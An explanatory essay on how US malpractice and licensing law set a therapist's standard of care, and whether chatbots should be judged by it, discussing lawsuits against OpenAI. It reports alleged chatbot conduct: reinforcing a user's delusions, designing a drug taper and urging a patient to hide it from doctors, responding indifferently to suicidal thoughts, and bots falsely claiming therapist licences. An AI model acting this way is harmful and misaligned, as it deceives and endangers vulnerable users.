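# Should Conversational AI Be Held to a Professional Standard of Care in Mental Health?

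## How the law sets a therapist's standard of care and scope of practice

Conversational AI is software that replies to people in ordinary language, by text or voice. The best-known example is ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, which people use for tasks ranging from writing code to planning holidays. Developers market therapy chatbots as support for mental health, while companion chatbots simulate a friend, partner or fictional character. People confide in all three kinds about loneliness, depression and thoughts of suicide.

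Two bodies of American law govern human therapists. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, lets a patient sue over careless treatment. Licensing law determines who may offer treatment. A chatbot holds no licence, and courts have not settled what its maker owes a user in crisis. Lawyers, clinicians and developers disagree about whether the rules for therapists should apply to chatbots, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what those rules require.

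OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (abnormally raised mood and energy). The technology newsletter Platformer noted that ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so these percentages come to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

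Both figures are uncertain. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect because they are so rare. Its system has to tolerate false alarms to catch a useful share of them, just as an accurate test for a rare disease can still flag more healthy people than sick ones. Some users fall into more than one category, so adding the figures would count them more than once. The figures could just as easily be too low, since a person can be in danger without writing anything explicit.

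OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer rate. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company's May safety update, described these cases as rare but gave no number. The user base has grown since then. Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, said in November 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. If the 2025 percentages still held, they would represent about 1.8 million and 840,000 people. These figures are extrapolations and may be wrong, because the models, the users and the detection methods have all changed since 2025.

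### Negligence and the reasonable person

Negligence is the part of tort law that deals with carelessness. The injured person (the plaintiff) has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage against the person she sues (the defendant).

A duty is a legal obligation to take care toward a particular person. Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law requires in the circumstances. For causation, the plaintiff usually has to show that proper care by the defendant would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Damage is the harm itself, which a court values in money. The plaintiff must prove all four to win. A driver who runs a red light on an empty street has been careless, but nobody can sue him because nobody was hurt. A stranger who watches someone drown may be acting terribly, but in most American states he has no legal duty to help.

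In most situations, the law's standard of care is that of a reasonable, ordinarily prudent person. An English court established this standard in 1837 in *Vaughan v. Menlove*. A farmer had built a hayrick near his neighbour's cottages, and people warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire. He replied that he would chance it, and the rick caught fire and burned the cottages down. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his own, perhaps limited, judgement. The judges held him to the standard of a prudent man, which did not vary with each person's abilities.

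The professional standard of care requires people with special training to use the care, skill and knowledge expected of competent members of their profession. Courts compare a clinical social worker with competent clinical social workers, and a psychiatrist with competent psychiatrists. They generally make no allowance for inexperience, so a therapist in her first month of practice must meet the same standard as a colleague with ten years' experience. The standard does not require excellence, and a patient who fares badly after competent treatment has no claim.

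The professional standard also requires more action than the ordinary one. Mark Hall explains in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* that the change comes when a provider undertakes a patient's care. Before then, ordinary negligence law makes a person answerable only for the risks he creates. Afterwards, the provider has affirmative duties to ask questions, diagnose, treat and follow up. Suppose a man tells a friend that he has been thinking of suicide. In most circumstances, the friend has no legal duty to act. If the man tells his therapist the same thing, she must respond as a competent therapist would, and she can breach her duty by staying silent. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court extended a therapist's duty to a third person whom the patient threatens.

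It takes very little to start such a relationship. Courts have found one where the patient had merely made an appointment, or where a provider had talked briefly about the case with a colleague. Hall calls this a "hair trigger" and contrasts it with legal practice, where lawyers commonly discuss a matter with a potential client before either commits. Hall helped draft a recent restatement of malpractice law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow the Institute's summaries of the law. Hall and his colleagues recommended similarly letting providers assess a patient before the relationship begins, except in an emergency.

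### What an expert witness does

Few jurors know what a competent psychologist does when a patient mentions suicide, so the plaintiff in a malpractice case has to bring a witness who does. Jurors in a car crash case can judge the driving for themselves, since most of them drive. In practice, the outcome of a malpractice case depends on the plaintiff's witness.

In roughly half the states, before a malpractice case can proceed, the plaintiff must file a certificate or affidavit from a qualified professional who has reviewed the facts and thinks the claim has merit. Later the judge decides whether the expert may testify. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, experts may qualify by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, provided that their opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. State courts, which hear most malpractice cases, apply their own rules, many of which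 are narrower. In Michigan, for instance, the expert must have spent most of her working time in the year before the events practising or teaching the defendant's own profession. Legislatures adopted such conditions partly to keep out people who testify for a living.

The plaintiff's expert tells the jury what competent members of the profession do in the defendant's situation, then uses the records to show where the defendant fell short. She or a second expert must also explain how the lapse led to the harm. If she testifies only that she would have handled the patient differently, the judge may dismiss the case, because competent practitioners often handle patients differently.

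The defence brings its own expert, who usually contradicts the plaintiff's. Judges once treated such disagreement as a reason to stop the trial. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) cites a federal appeals court that approved a dismissal in 1953 on the ground that a lay jury should not settle a medical question that divided doctors. Today the jury normally hears both experts and chooses between them. Each side's lawyer tries to discredit the other's expert by asking about fees, earlier testimony, and guidelines or textbooks that contradict the expert's evidence. The defendant can also invoke a doctrine that a practitioner meets the standard by following either of two respectable schools of thought in the profession. This doctrine matters a good deal in psychotherapy, where a cognitive-behavioural therapist and a psychoanalyst may treat the same depression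 very differently.

Peters, a law professor, reviewed studies that compare malpractice verdicts with the opinions of independent doctors on the same cases. Patients won about half of the trials that the doctors thought they should win, about a third of the toss-ups, and 10% to 20% of the cases that the doctors considered weak. The doctors disagreed with one another in 25% to 30% of cases, more often than juries found for patients with weak cases. Peters concludes that jurors who cannot choose between two experts find for the defendant, as the burden of proof requires. These findings don't support the common fear that juries punish professionals out of sympathy for the injured, but the evidence is limited. Most claims settle or lapse before trial, so the cases that reach a verdict are an unusual sample, and the studies concern doctors in general rather than therapists.

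A malpractice plaintiff without an expert witness will usually lose before trial. The exceptions are cases that anyone can judge, such as when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. The American Law Institute's *Torts: Medical Malpractice* has a section on this principle, called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). The nearest equivalent in mental health is a therapist who starts a sexual relationship with a patient. Almost all other claims against therapists, including nearly all those involving suicide, require an expert.

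### Custom and the 2024 Restatement

The expert could compare the defendant with what members of the profession usually do or with what they ought to do. In most trades, the standard since 1932 has been what they ought to do. That year, Judge Learned Hand decided a case about two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, that had lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, which would have brought in the storm warnings. The owners pointed out that hardly anyone in the business supplied radios to tugs, but Hand held them liable because a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". On this view, custom is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury is free to find the custom itself careless.

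According to Peters, physicians began the twentieth century under the same rule as everyone else, but as their social standing rose, courts came to define their standard of care by what other doctors customarily did. *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025), a Healthcare Perspectives Blog post, quotes older cases that refer to the profession's "customary and proper methods" of diagnosing and treating both mental and physical conditions. In 2017 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a decision that exempted customary care from scientific testing or proof that it worked, because it was customary.

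Judges gave two reasons for letting doctors set their own legal standard. Lay jurors cannot work out for themselves what good treatment is, but they can tell whether a doctor did what other doctors do. Judges also expected doctors, unlike tug owners, to put patients' interests above their own when settling on customary practices. The Arizona Supreme Court relied on the second reason in a 1985 case against Volkswagen to explain why car engineers cannot set their own legal standard. It reasoned that companies weigh profit, whereas the medical profession sets its standards chiefly to protect the public. On that reasoning, deferring to a profession's customs makes little sense unless the profession can be trusted to put the public's interests first.

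The best-known attack on the privilege was *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a Washington State case. Barbara Helling had seen her ophthalmologists for years about her contact lenses. By the time they tested her eye pressure, she was 32 and had lost most of her field of vision to glaucoma. Experts on both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under forty, since only about one in 25,000 of them has the disease. The state's supreme court still found the doctors negligent as a matter of law. The judges reasoned that the test was cheap, simple and harmless, and cited the *T.J. Hooper*. The decision alarmed doctors, the legislature passed a statute the next year meant to restore the professional test, and few courts elsewhere followed. The case remains a standard warning against judges doing their own cost-benefit analysis of a clinical practice. A test that is harmless in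 itself can lead to false alarms and needless treatment when doctors give it to 25,000 people to find one case.

Other states moved away from custom more quietly. By 2000, Peters counted twelve jurisdictions that had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine more that referred to what a reasonable physician would do. Many others kept the old wording but let experts testify that care was "acceptable" or "appropriate" without asking how common it was. A practical reason is that hardly any expert knows what fraction of colleagues would have acted as the defendant did.

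The American Law Institute approved its Restatement of the law of medical malpractice on 21 May 2024, as Practical Neurology reported in *Updated Medical Malpractice Legal Standards Detailed in New Report* (2025). Section 5 defines reasonable care as the level of skill, knowledge and care that is "regarded as competent among similar medical providers", taking the circumstances into account. Custom is still evidence of reasonable care, often strong evidence, but prevailing practice may fall short of what the profession itself regards as competent. When it does, a defendant cannot avoid liability by showing that others do the same. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) adds that the Restatement also gives weight to evidence-based practice guidelines but leaves open how courts should treat guidelines of uneven quality.

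Peters, who advised the drafters and favours the change, argues that the custom rule protected doctors who were slow to adopt better methods and exposed innovators to liability. Fifteen years after a major study had shown that tight control of blood sugar prevents complications of diabetes, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of annual tests. Cardiologists who perform invasive procedures recommend them far more often than those who do not. University doctors have told him that using discredited methods felt safer in court than departing from what other doctors did.

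Sources disagree somewhat about how much power this gives a jury. *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, from a UNLV casebook, describes section 5 as a "reasonable physician" test. Peters reports that the Reporters deliberately avoided that phrase, apparently because they feared jurors would invent their own medical norms, though he thinks the two wordings have the same effect in practice. Earlier drafts presumed that custom set the standard, but the Reporters removed the presumption after lawyers for patients objected. Under the final wording, a jury can reject a common practice only if it has evidence that competent members of the profession reject it too. Barbara Helling would probably lose under section 5, because her own experts conceded that competent ophthalmologists did not test people of her age.

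A Restatement binds no court until judges adopt it, but this one has already been cited outside cases about surgery and drugs. When the United States Supreme Court decided a case about talk therapy in March 2026, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent used section 5 to define the standard of care that states enforce against licensed counsellors.

### Licensing and scope of practice

Licensing law, unlike malpractice law, applies before anyone has been hurt. A licensing law can protect a title, so that anyone may do the work but only licence holders may use the title. Alternatively, it can reserve the work itself for licence holders, so that anyone else who does it breaks the law, whatever they call themselves.

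The law can protect a professional title, restrict who may provide certain treatment, or do both. The United Kingdom protects the title "clinical psychologist", but anyone may practise as a "psychotherapist" or "counsellor". In Ontario, Canada, only members of certain regulated professions may use psychotherapy, within a therapeutic relationship, to treat a serious disorder of thought, mood, perception or memory that may seriously impair a person's judgement or functioning. A friend's advice about a break-up falls outside that definition, and so does much ordinary counselling. Most American states both protect titles such as "psychologist" and forbid the practice of psychology or psychotherapy without a licence. Some states have been much looser than others. For decades, Colorado let people without a licence practise psychotherapy if they joined a state register, which it closed to newcomers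 in 2020. Most statutes also make exceptions, commonly for clergy giving pastoral counsel and for students under supervision.

A professional's scope of practice is the set of acts that their licence permits. Psychiatrists are physicians and may prescribe drugs. Psychologists may diagnose, test and provide talk therapy, but may prescribe in only a handful of states. To obtain a licence, a psychologist typically needs to earn a doctorate, complete a period of supervised practice and pass a national examination. A clinical social worker needs a master's degree and, in many states, around 3,000 supervised hours. Professionals who practise outside their scope risk discipline even if the patient is satisfied with the result.

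State boards run the licensing system. Most board members belong to the profession, usually alongside a few members of the public. A board investigates complaints and can reprimand a practitioner, order further training or supervision, or suspend or revoke the licence. Against people who never had a licence, it relies mainly on injunctions and referral to a prosecutor, since unlicensed practice is a crime in most states, often a misdemeanour.

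Because therapists work by talking, the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech limits licensing law in therapy in a way it seldom does in surgery. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a licensed counsellor who offered only talk therapy challenged Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors, meaning attempts to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. According to The ALI Adviser, the Supreme Court held that the ban, as applied to talk therapy, regulated speech according to its viewpoint, since a counsellor could affirm a client's identity but could not help the client change it. The Court sent the case back for stricter First Amendment review. *Chiles v. Salazar*, a post on the legal blog Notice & Comment, traces the reasoning to a 2018 decision in which the Court declined to treat "professional speech" as a category with weaker protection.

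Colorado had argued that its ban worked like malpractice law. The majority disagreed because, under the Restatement, malpractice law sometimes allows a patient to agree to treatment that departs from the prevailing standard, whereas the Colorado statute did not. Justice Jackson saw the ban as another of the limits that states have long set on harmful treatment. The majority's contrast suggests that an ordinary malpractice suit over a therapist's words stands on firmer legal ground than a statute that forbids a therapist to express a view, though lower courts have yet to work out how much firmer.

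Licensing and malpractice law have opposite strengths. A licensing board can keep an incompetent person from treating any patient before harm occurs, without waiting for a victim who has the money and stamina to sue. But it also keeps out some competent people, which makes treatment scarcer and more expensive for everyone. A licence is also weak evidence of how a therapist treated a particular patient. A malpractice trial examines that treatment in great detail, but years later, and only when the injury is serious and a lawyer is willing to take the case. Its effect beyond that case depends on how much the prospect of being sued makes other therapists more careful.

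Standard of care and scope of practice can both be at issue in one lawsuit when a person without a licence treats someone and harm follows. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a plaintiff can use the breach of a safety statute to establish, or presume, a lack of due care. New York's highest court declined to treat a missing licence this way in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), in which a woman became paralysed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no licence to practise medicine. The judges held that the missing licence did not show unskilful treatment, and that she had to prove he had fallen short of the care and skill of the qualified practitioners whose work he was doing. The legislature later reversed the rule for unlicensed medical practice in New York, making the lack of authority prima facie evidence of negligence, which is enough to support a verdict unless the defendant answers it.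 States still differ on whether a missing licence can prove negligence.

### A trial after a patient's suicide

An invented case shows how these rules apply together. A psychologist has been treating a 41-year-old man for depression once a week for five months. Her intake form records that he attempted suicide six years ago. His marriage ends, and at his next session he says that his children might be better off without him. She asks him to promise to call her before doing anything, and he promises. Her note reads: "Some passive suicidal thoughts, no plan, agreed to call. Continue weekly." He misses his session the following week, and her office sends an automatic message about the missed-appointment fee. He dies three days later, and his family sues her.

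No one disputes that she owed him a duty of care, because she had been treating him for months. The dispute is over whether she breached it, so the jury needs to know what competent care required after that remark about his children.

The standard of care first required a proper risk assessment. A competent clinician asks directly about suicide, including how often the thoughts come, whether the patient intends to act on them, whether he has a plan and the means to carry it out, and what has held him back so far. Standard questionnaires exist for this purpose. The clinician considers the answers alongside what she already knows, here an earlier attempt, a depressive illness and a recent loss, and judges how serious and immediate the danger is.

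The clinician then makes a plan that fits this judgement, usually with the safety plan devised by the psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown. This is a short document that clinician and patient write together. It lists the patient's warning signs, things he can do alone to cope, people and places that offer distraction, people he can ask for help, professionals and crisis lines to call, and steps to make his surroundings safer. If the danger is greater, the clinician may see him more often, involve his family with his consent, refer him for medication or arrange a hospital admission. Admitting a patient against his will is lawful only if he meets a strict legal test of danger, and it carries risks, including that he never confides in a therapist again.

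A competent clinician consults a colleague when she is unsure and follows up with patients, especially when one at risk misses a session. She records what she asked, what the patient answered, which options she considered, and why she chose the one she did. These records help the next clinician. They also tend to decide trials over a patient's death, because the patient can't testify and a jury may discount the memory of a defendant with much to lose.

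The family's expert, a psychologist in the same kind of practice, would criticize the defendant's process rather than claim that the defendant should have foreseen the death, because clinicians predict suicide poorly and the jury would soon hear that. The note records no questions about intent or means and gives no sign that the assessment considered the earlier attempt. The defendant made no safety plan and consulted no one. When the patient, whose marriage had just ended, missed his appointment a week after speaking of suicide, nobody telephoned him. The expert would testify that any competent psychologist would have taken most of the omitted steps, and that none of them takes more than an hour.

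The defence expert would say that the defendant used her clinical judgement. Thoughts of this kind are common in depression, and most patients who have them never act on them. The defendant knew this man well, and her note that he had no plan shows that she asked about one. Weekly outpatient treatment is an accepted response to passive thoughts without a plan, and busy therapists write short notes. The expert would also caution the jury that hindsight makes every earlier remark look like a warning sign.

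The promise is a "no-suicide contract". Therapists used these for decades, and some still do, but no good evidence has been found that they prevent suicide, and many specialists now advise against relying on them. Under a strict custom rule, the defence expert could say that plenty of psychologists ask for a promise, and that testimony might be enough. Under section 5, the family's expert can reply that competent psychologists no longer regard the promise as a substitute for a safety plan, no matter how many of their colleagues still use it, and the jury may believe her.

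Even if it does, the family must also prove causation, which may be their hardest task. Courts once tended to treat suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They are now much less inclined to do so when the defendant was treating the patient, because preventing suicide was part of the care she had undertaken. But the family still has to show that proper care would, more likely than not, have saved him.

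The best-known evidence on safety planning shows how hard it can be to prove causation. In 2018 Stanley, Brown and colleagues published a comparison of 1,640 suicidal patients at emergency departments for American veterans. Some received a safety plan and follow-up telephone calls, and the others received the usual care. Over six months, 3.03% of the first group showed suicidal behaviour, against 5.29% of the second. That is a large benefit by the standards of the field, but the researchers did not assign patients to the groups at random, and deaths were only part of the suicidal behaviour they counted. Even at face value, the plan and calls prevented only a little over two fifths of the events. A defence lawyer would argue that any particular event was therefore more likely than not to have happened anyway. The family's expert would have to answer that this man's chances were better than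 average, or that closer care of every kind, taken together, would probably have saved him. Some states soften the rule by letting a plaintiff recover for a lost chance of survival, a doctrine covered in section 8 of the Restatement. In states that refuse, the family could prove every lapse and still recover nothing.

They could also complain to the state psychology board, without a lawyer or an expert. The board would review the same thin note and missed call. It could not compensate the man's children, but it could put the psychologist under supervision for a year or send her on a course about suicidal patients, without having to decide whether a safety plan would have kept him alive.

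## The case for holding a chatbot to a therapist's standard

Suppose the man in the invented case had told a chatbot, instead of a psychologist, that his children might be better off without him. He has talked to it most evenings for five months. It replies warmly, asks how long he has felt this way and suggests a breathing exercise. Some lawyers and clinicians think a court should examine that conversation as it would the psychologist's session, by asking whether a competent therapist would have questioned him about his intentions, taken account of the earlier attempt and written a safety plan with him. Under this functional argument, the standard depends on the work being done, regardless of who does it or whether they hold a licence.

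The standard largely determines who testifies. If the court treats the developer as an ordinary company, the family's main expert will probably be an engineer, and the jury will hear about software testing and industry practice. Under the professional standard, the expert will be a psychologist who has read the transcript. She would have far better evidence than the expert in the malpractice case, who had only an eleven-word note.

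### Unlicensed healers in court

The American Law Institute made the functional idea a general rule in 1965, in section 299A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which Ternus (1997) quotes for the Iowa Supreme Court in *Hartig v. Francois*. Anyone who undertakes work in a profession or trade must have the skill and knowledge that members "in good standing" normally have in similar communities, unless he claims to have more or less. The rule applies once the defendant has undertaken the work, covers plumbers and pilots as well as doctors, and does not mention licences.

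Courts had been applying the idea to unlicensed healers long before that. In *Nelson v. Harrington* (1888), the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard a case against a "clairvoyant physician" who diagnosed patients in a trance, without examining them. He wanted the jury to compare him with other clairvoyants. Justice Lyon refused, because clairvoyants shared a way of getting ideas but had no common rules for treatment, and so did not count as a separate school of medicine. He held that anyone who sets up as a physician, "whether duly licensed or not", must show the skill of physicians in good standing, so a healer who relied on trances bore the risk that they were wrong.

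The same reasoning applies easily to chatbots. If the source of a healer's advice is irrelevant, it should not matter that a chatbot produces its advice by predicting text. A developer that wants a jury to compare its chatbot with other chatbots instead would first have to show that chatbots follow shared rules of treatment.

The best-known case is *Brown v. Shyne*, 151 N.E. 197 (1926), in which a New York patient sued an unlicensed chiropractor. She had gone to him with laryngitis, and a jury awarded her $10,000 for the paralysis that followed her ninth treatment. The trial judge had told the jurors that they could count the missing licence as some evidence of negligence. New York's highest court ordered a new trial because a licence "confers no additional skill upon the practitioner". The same treatment from a careless licensed practitioner would have injured her just as badly.

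The majority in *Brown v. Shyne* nevertheless held the chiropractor to the standards of those who "offer treatment lawfully", simply because he had offered to treat the patient. A plaintiff who relies on the case against a chatbot's maker therefore gets the therapist's standard, but she still needs a psychologist's testimony to prove a breach.

A dissenting judge thought it strange to hold the chiropractor to the standards of a profession that the law forbade him to practise. He would have made him pay for any injury his treatment caused, careless or not. This objection is harder to answer in the case of chatbots, because the chiropractor could have studied and applied for a licence, and a chatbot has no comparable option. A court that judges a chatbot as a therapist may also seem to be accepting it as one.

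The professional label can also hurt plaintiffs. In *Monahan v. Devinny* (1928), New York's Appellate Division followed *Brown* in a case against chiropractors whose patient had also become paralysed. Because the claim was now one for malpractice, a two-year time limit applied, and it had run out. The patient argued unsuccessfully that the limit could not protect people practising illegally. Only a possible contract claim for fees, nursing costs and similar expenses remained. Someone who asks for a therapist's standard today may likewise face shorter deadlines or have to file an expert's certificate first. But many modern protections for defendants, such as California's cap on malpractice damages for pain and suffering, cover only licensed providers.

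### *Lines v. OpenAI*

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI have begun to invoke licensing law, usually in addition to claiming that ChatGPT is a defective product. The most developed version of this argument is in Tech Justice Law's complaint in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, dated 1 July 2026. Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. He alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his religious delusions for weeks during a manic episode.

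Lines's fifth claim begins with section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code, which forbids anyone without a physician's certificate to practise medicine, attempt to practise it, or present themselves as practising it. His lawyers say OpenAI broke this law when ChatGPT explained the cause of his chronic nerve pain and advised him about the medication he took for it.

They then turn to section 669 of the Evidence Code, California's version of negligence per se. It presumes that a defendant failed to take due care if the plaintiff meets four conditions:

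- The defendant violated a statute. For Lines, this is the ban on unlicensed medicine.
- The violation caused the injury. His lawyers allege that dangerous medical advice led to his injuries.
- The injury came from the kind of event that the statute was meant to prevent. They say section 2052 exists to prevent harm from medical services by people without the training to provide them.
- The injured person belongs to the group that the statute protects. Here that is anyone who seeks medical care.

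If a court accepts all four, the burden of proof shifts and OpenAI has to show that it took due care. An undecided jury should then find for Lines, whereas in an ordinary malpractice case it would find for the defendant.

The lawyers also cite a second statute, section 4999.9, in case the first fails. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and lets the authorities enforce California's existing bans on misleading health care titles against companies that develop or deploy AI. It also bars companies from using any term or phrase, in an AI system's advertising or functioning, that implies a licensed human is providing the care. Enforcement is administrative, but Tech Justice Law contends that the presumption applies whether or not a statute lets private people sue.

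The claim under section 4999.9 looks weak. The conversations before his attempt took place nine months before the section took effect, and courts seldom apply a new statute to earlier conduct unless the legislature clearly wanted them to. His lawyers also don't identify, within this claim, a phrase in which ChatGPT said it was licensed. They argue that giving such advice implied a licence, which is a weak argument because the section refers to terms, letters and phrases. They must also show that he relied on ChatGPT as the equivalent of a licensed professional, but the rest of the complaint describes a man who had come to believe he was talking with God.

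The claim under section 2052 has no timing problem, but it is much narrower than the lawsuit. It concerns advice about pain and medication, so his lawyers will have to connect that advice, and not only the religious conversations, to what happened. The presumption would spare the lawyers from proving what a competent clinician would have said, a comparison central to the functional argument. None of the seven claims rests on section 299A.

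### Unfair competition and the epilepsy suit

Other plaintiffs have used California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025), over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, accuses OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence, which section 2903 of the state's Business and Professions Code prohibits. The Raines' lawyers say ChatGPT used "open-ended prompting and clinical empathy" to change Adam's feelings and behaviour, and that it bypassed a state law that generally requires a parent's involvement when a minor receives counselling. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a similar claim made in November 2025 by the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23.

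Private plaintiffs can't recover damages under this law. They can get back money they paid, which for the Raines means a monthly ChatGPT subscription, and ask for a court order, which could matter a great deal. The Raines want an order that would, among other things, make ChatGPT end conversations about methods of self-harm and subject OpenAI to quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

A lawsuit from October 2026 fits the functional argument better than any of these. The parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon software engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine when it designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They say she reduced her dose to zero. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* dates her death to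 February 2026 and reports an allegation that the chatbot advised her to hide the change from her doctors. No court has tested the claim that the taper contributed to her death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

Writing a schedule for one patient to come off a prescribed drug is a clinician's work, and any neurologist could tell a jury how a competent colleague would have done it. Emotional support is harder to classify because friends and priests also offer it. The argument that a chatbot doing a clinician's work should meet a clinician's standard is strong for tasks that only clinicians do, and it weakens as the conversation gets closer to the support a friend might give.

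The licensing claim has spread quickly. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued in July 2026, saying that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. OpenAI responded that it does not intend the chatbot to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covers a suit over advice on a man's mental health treatment. After a fatal accidental overdose, the family's side accused OpenAI in a statement of knowing that people used ChatGPT as a "de facto medical triage system", according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*.

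No court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot's maker can be found to have practised medicine or psychotherapy without a licence. McGuireWoods, a law firm that writes for technology companies facing such suits, called the legal theories behind them "untested" in December 2025, and a year later that still seems right.

### What clinicians say about the same conduct

Clinicians and researchers have made much of this case by comparing chatbots' replies with what a therapist is allowed to do. Brown University's *New study* (2025) describes research led by Zainab Iftikhar, a doctoral student in computer science. Seven peer counsellors trained in cognitive behavioural therapy held counselling chats with versions of GPT, Claude and Llama instructed to use the therapy's techniques. Three licensed clinical psychologists then reviewed simulated chats based on real human counselling conversations.

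The researchers identified 15 ethical risks in five groups. Chatbots ignored people's circumstances and gave everyone the same advice. They dominated conversations and sometimes reinforced false beliefs. They used phrases such as "I understand" that created a false sense of connection, which the researchers call deceptive empathy. They showed gender, cultural or religious bias. They also handled crises badly, sometimes responding indifferently to suicidal thoughts. Iftikhar accepts that human therapists can fail in these ways too, but says that therapists, unlike chatbots, answer to boards and can face malpractice claims.

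The study is good evidence that such failures happen. It was not designed to show how often they happen, or whether therapists fail less often, and developers have since replaced the models it tested. A breach of professional ethics is also not automatically a breach of the legal standard of care. The researchers drew on the American Psychological Association's ethics code, which by its own terms is not meant as a basis for civil liability. An expert witness could still cite the code, but would have to testify that competent therapists avoid the lapse in question.

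Deceptive empathy also fits awkwardly with the functional argument. The researchers object to a chatbot saying "I understand" because it is a machine, but a therapist who says the same thing is doing her job. A therapist's standard would therefore not cover this fault. Lines's lawyers cite the study in their claim that ChatGPT's design is defective, and the objection to a machine imitating empathy fits that claim better.

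*Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*, an editorial in the March 2026 issue of the Journal of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, focuses on general commercial chatbots. It sets aside products such as Wysa, which mental health professionals supervise and the maker offers as an addition to professional care. After reviewing reports of chatbots that went along with delusions or assisted suicidal users, the editorial concludes that licensed professionals who gave similar advice would probably be violating their duty and inviting a malpractice suit. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, made much the same point to the Federal Trade Commission in early 2025 about chatbots that posed as psychologists.

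Developers can answer that these are the worst conversations out of billions. That is a fair argument against banning chatbots but a poor defense in a malpractice case, where a surgeon can't excuse a botched operation by pointing to the thousand that went well.

### Whether a general-purpose chatbot offers therapy

Someone who markets a therapy chatbot for depression will struggle to deny that it offers help with depression. OpenAI can say that it supplies a program for answering questions, and that the program doesn't become a therapist when users confide in it. Ternus gives that position some support. Thomas Francois, who laid brick and stone veneer for a living, helped his son finish a retaining wall. Parts of it collapsed because the stones were too small for its height. The trial judge held Francois to the standard of a mason who built such walls and would have known the stones were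 too small. The Iowa Supreme Court reversed the decision because he had undertaken only manual labour.

But Francois had no part in choosing the stone. A chatbot that asks about symptoms, picks out a distorted thought and sets an exercise for the week is closer to the person who designed the wall. On this view, the same program can be like a labourer when it corrects a cover letter and like a mason an hour later, when the user describes his panic attacks. Lines's lawyers also quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as acknowledging that people use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". But that knowledge alone does not amount to an undertaking, any more than it does for booksellers who know that some customers buy self-help books because they can't afford a therapist.

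OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT provide evidence for both sides. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, under the February 2025 version, ChatGPT was supposed to support people who raised mental health topics but avoid diagnosing them or recommending particular treatments. OpenAI had plainly prepared for these conversations, but it had also tried to keep ChatGPT from providing treatment.

The Raines' lawyers rely on California's broad definition of psychotherapy, which includes using psychological methods to help someone change feelings or behaviour that are "socially ineffectual or maladaptive". Their quotation omits a condition from the same sentence of the statute, that this must happen "in a professional relationship". That condition keeps the definition from covering a good friend or an Alcoholics Anonymous sponsor. It also means the Raines have to show that a teenager and a subscription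 service had a professional relationship, which is close to the question they wanted to use the statute to settle.

Companies whose chatbots claim credentials have the weakest defence. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* recounts an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's platforms that claimed to be licensed therapists and made up licence numbers. Under section 299A, someone who claims greater skill is held to that level of skill.

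### Disclaimers

Section 299A also allows for a person who represents that he has less skill, and a notice that the chatbot is not a therapist seems to do that. But Lyon held that a practitioner is responsible for his treatment even when people know his methods, so the father's knowledge of the trances did not hurt the case of the clairvoyant's patient. Lyon left open whether a special contract could excuse the practitioner. In 1963 the California Supreme Court largely ruled out such contracts for hospitals in *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, when it refused to enforce a release that a patient had signed on admission.

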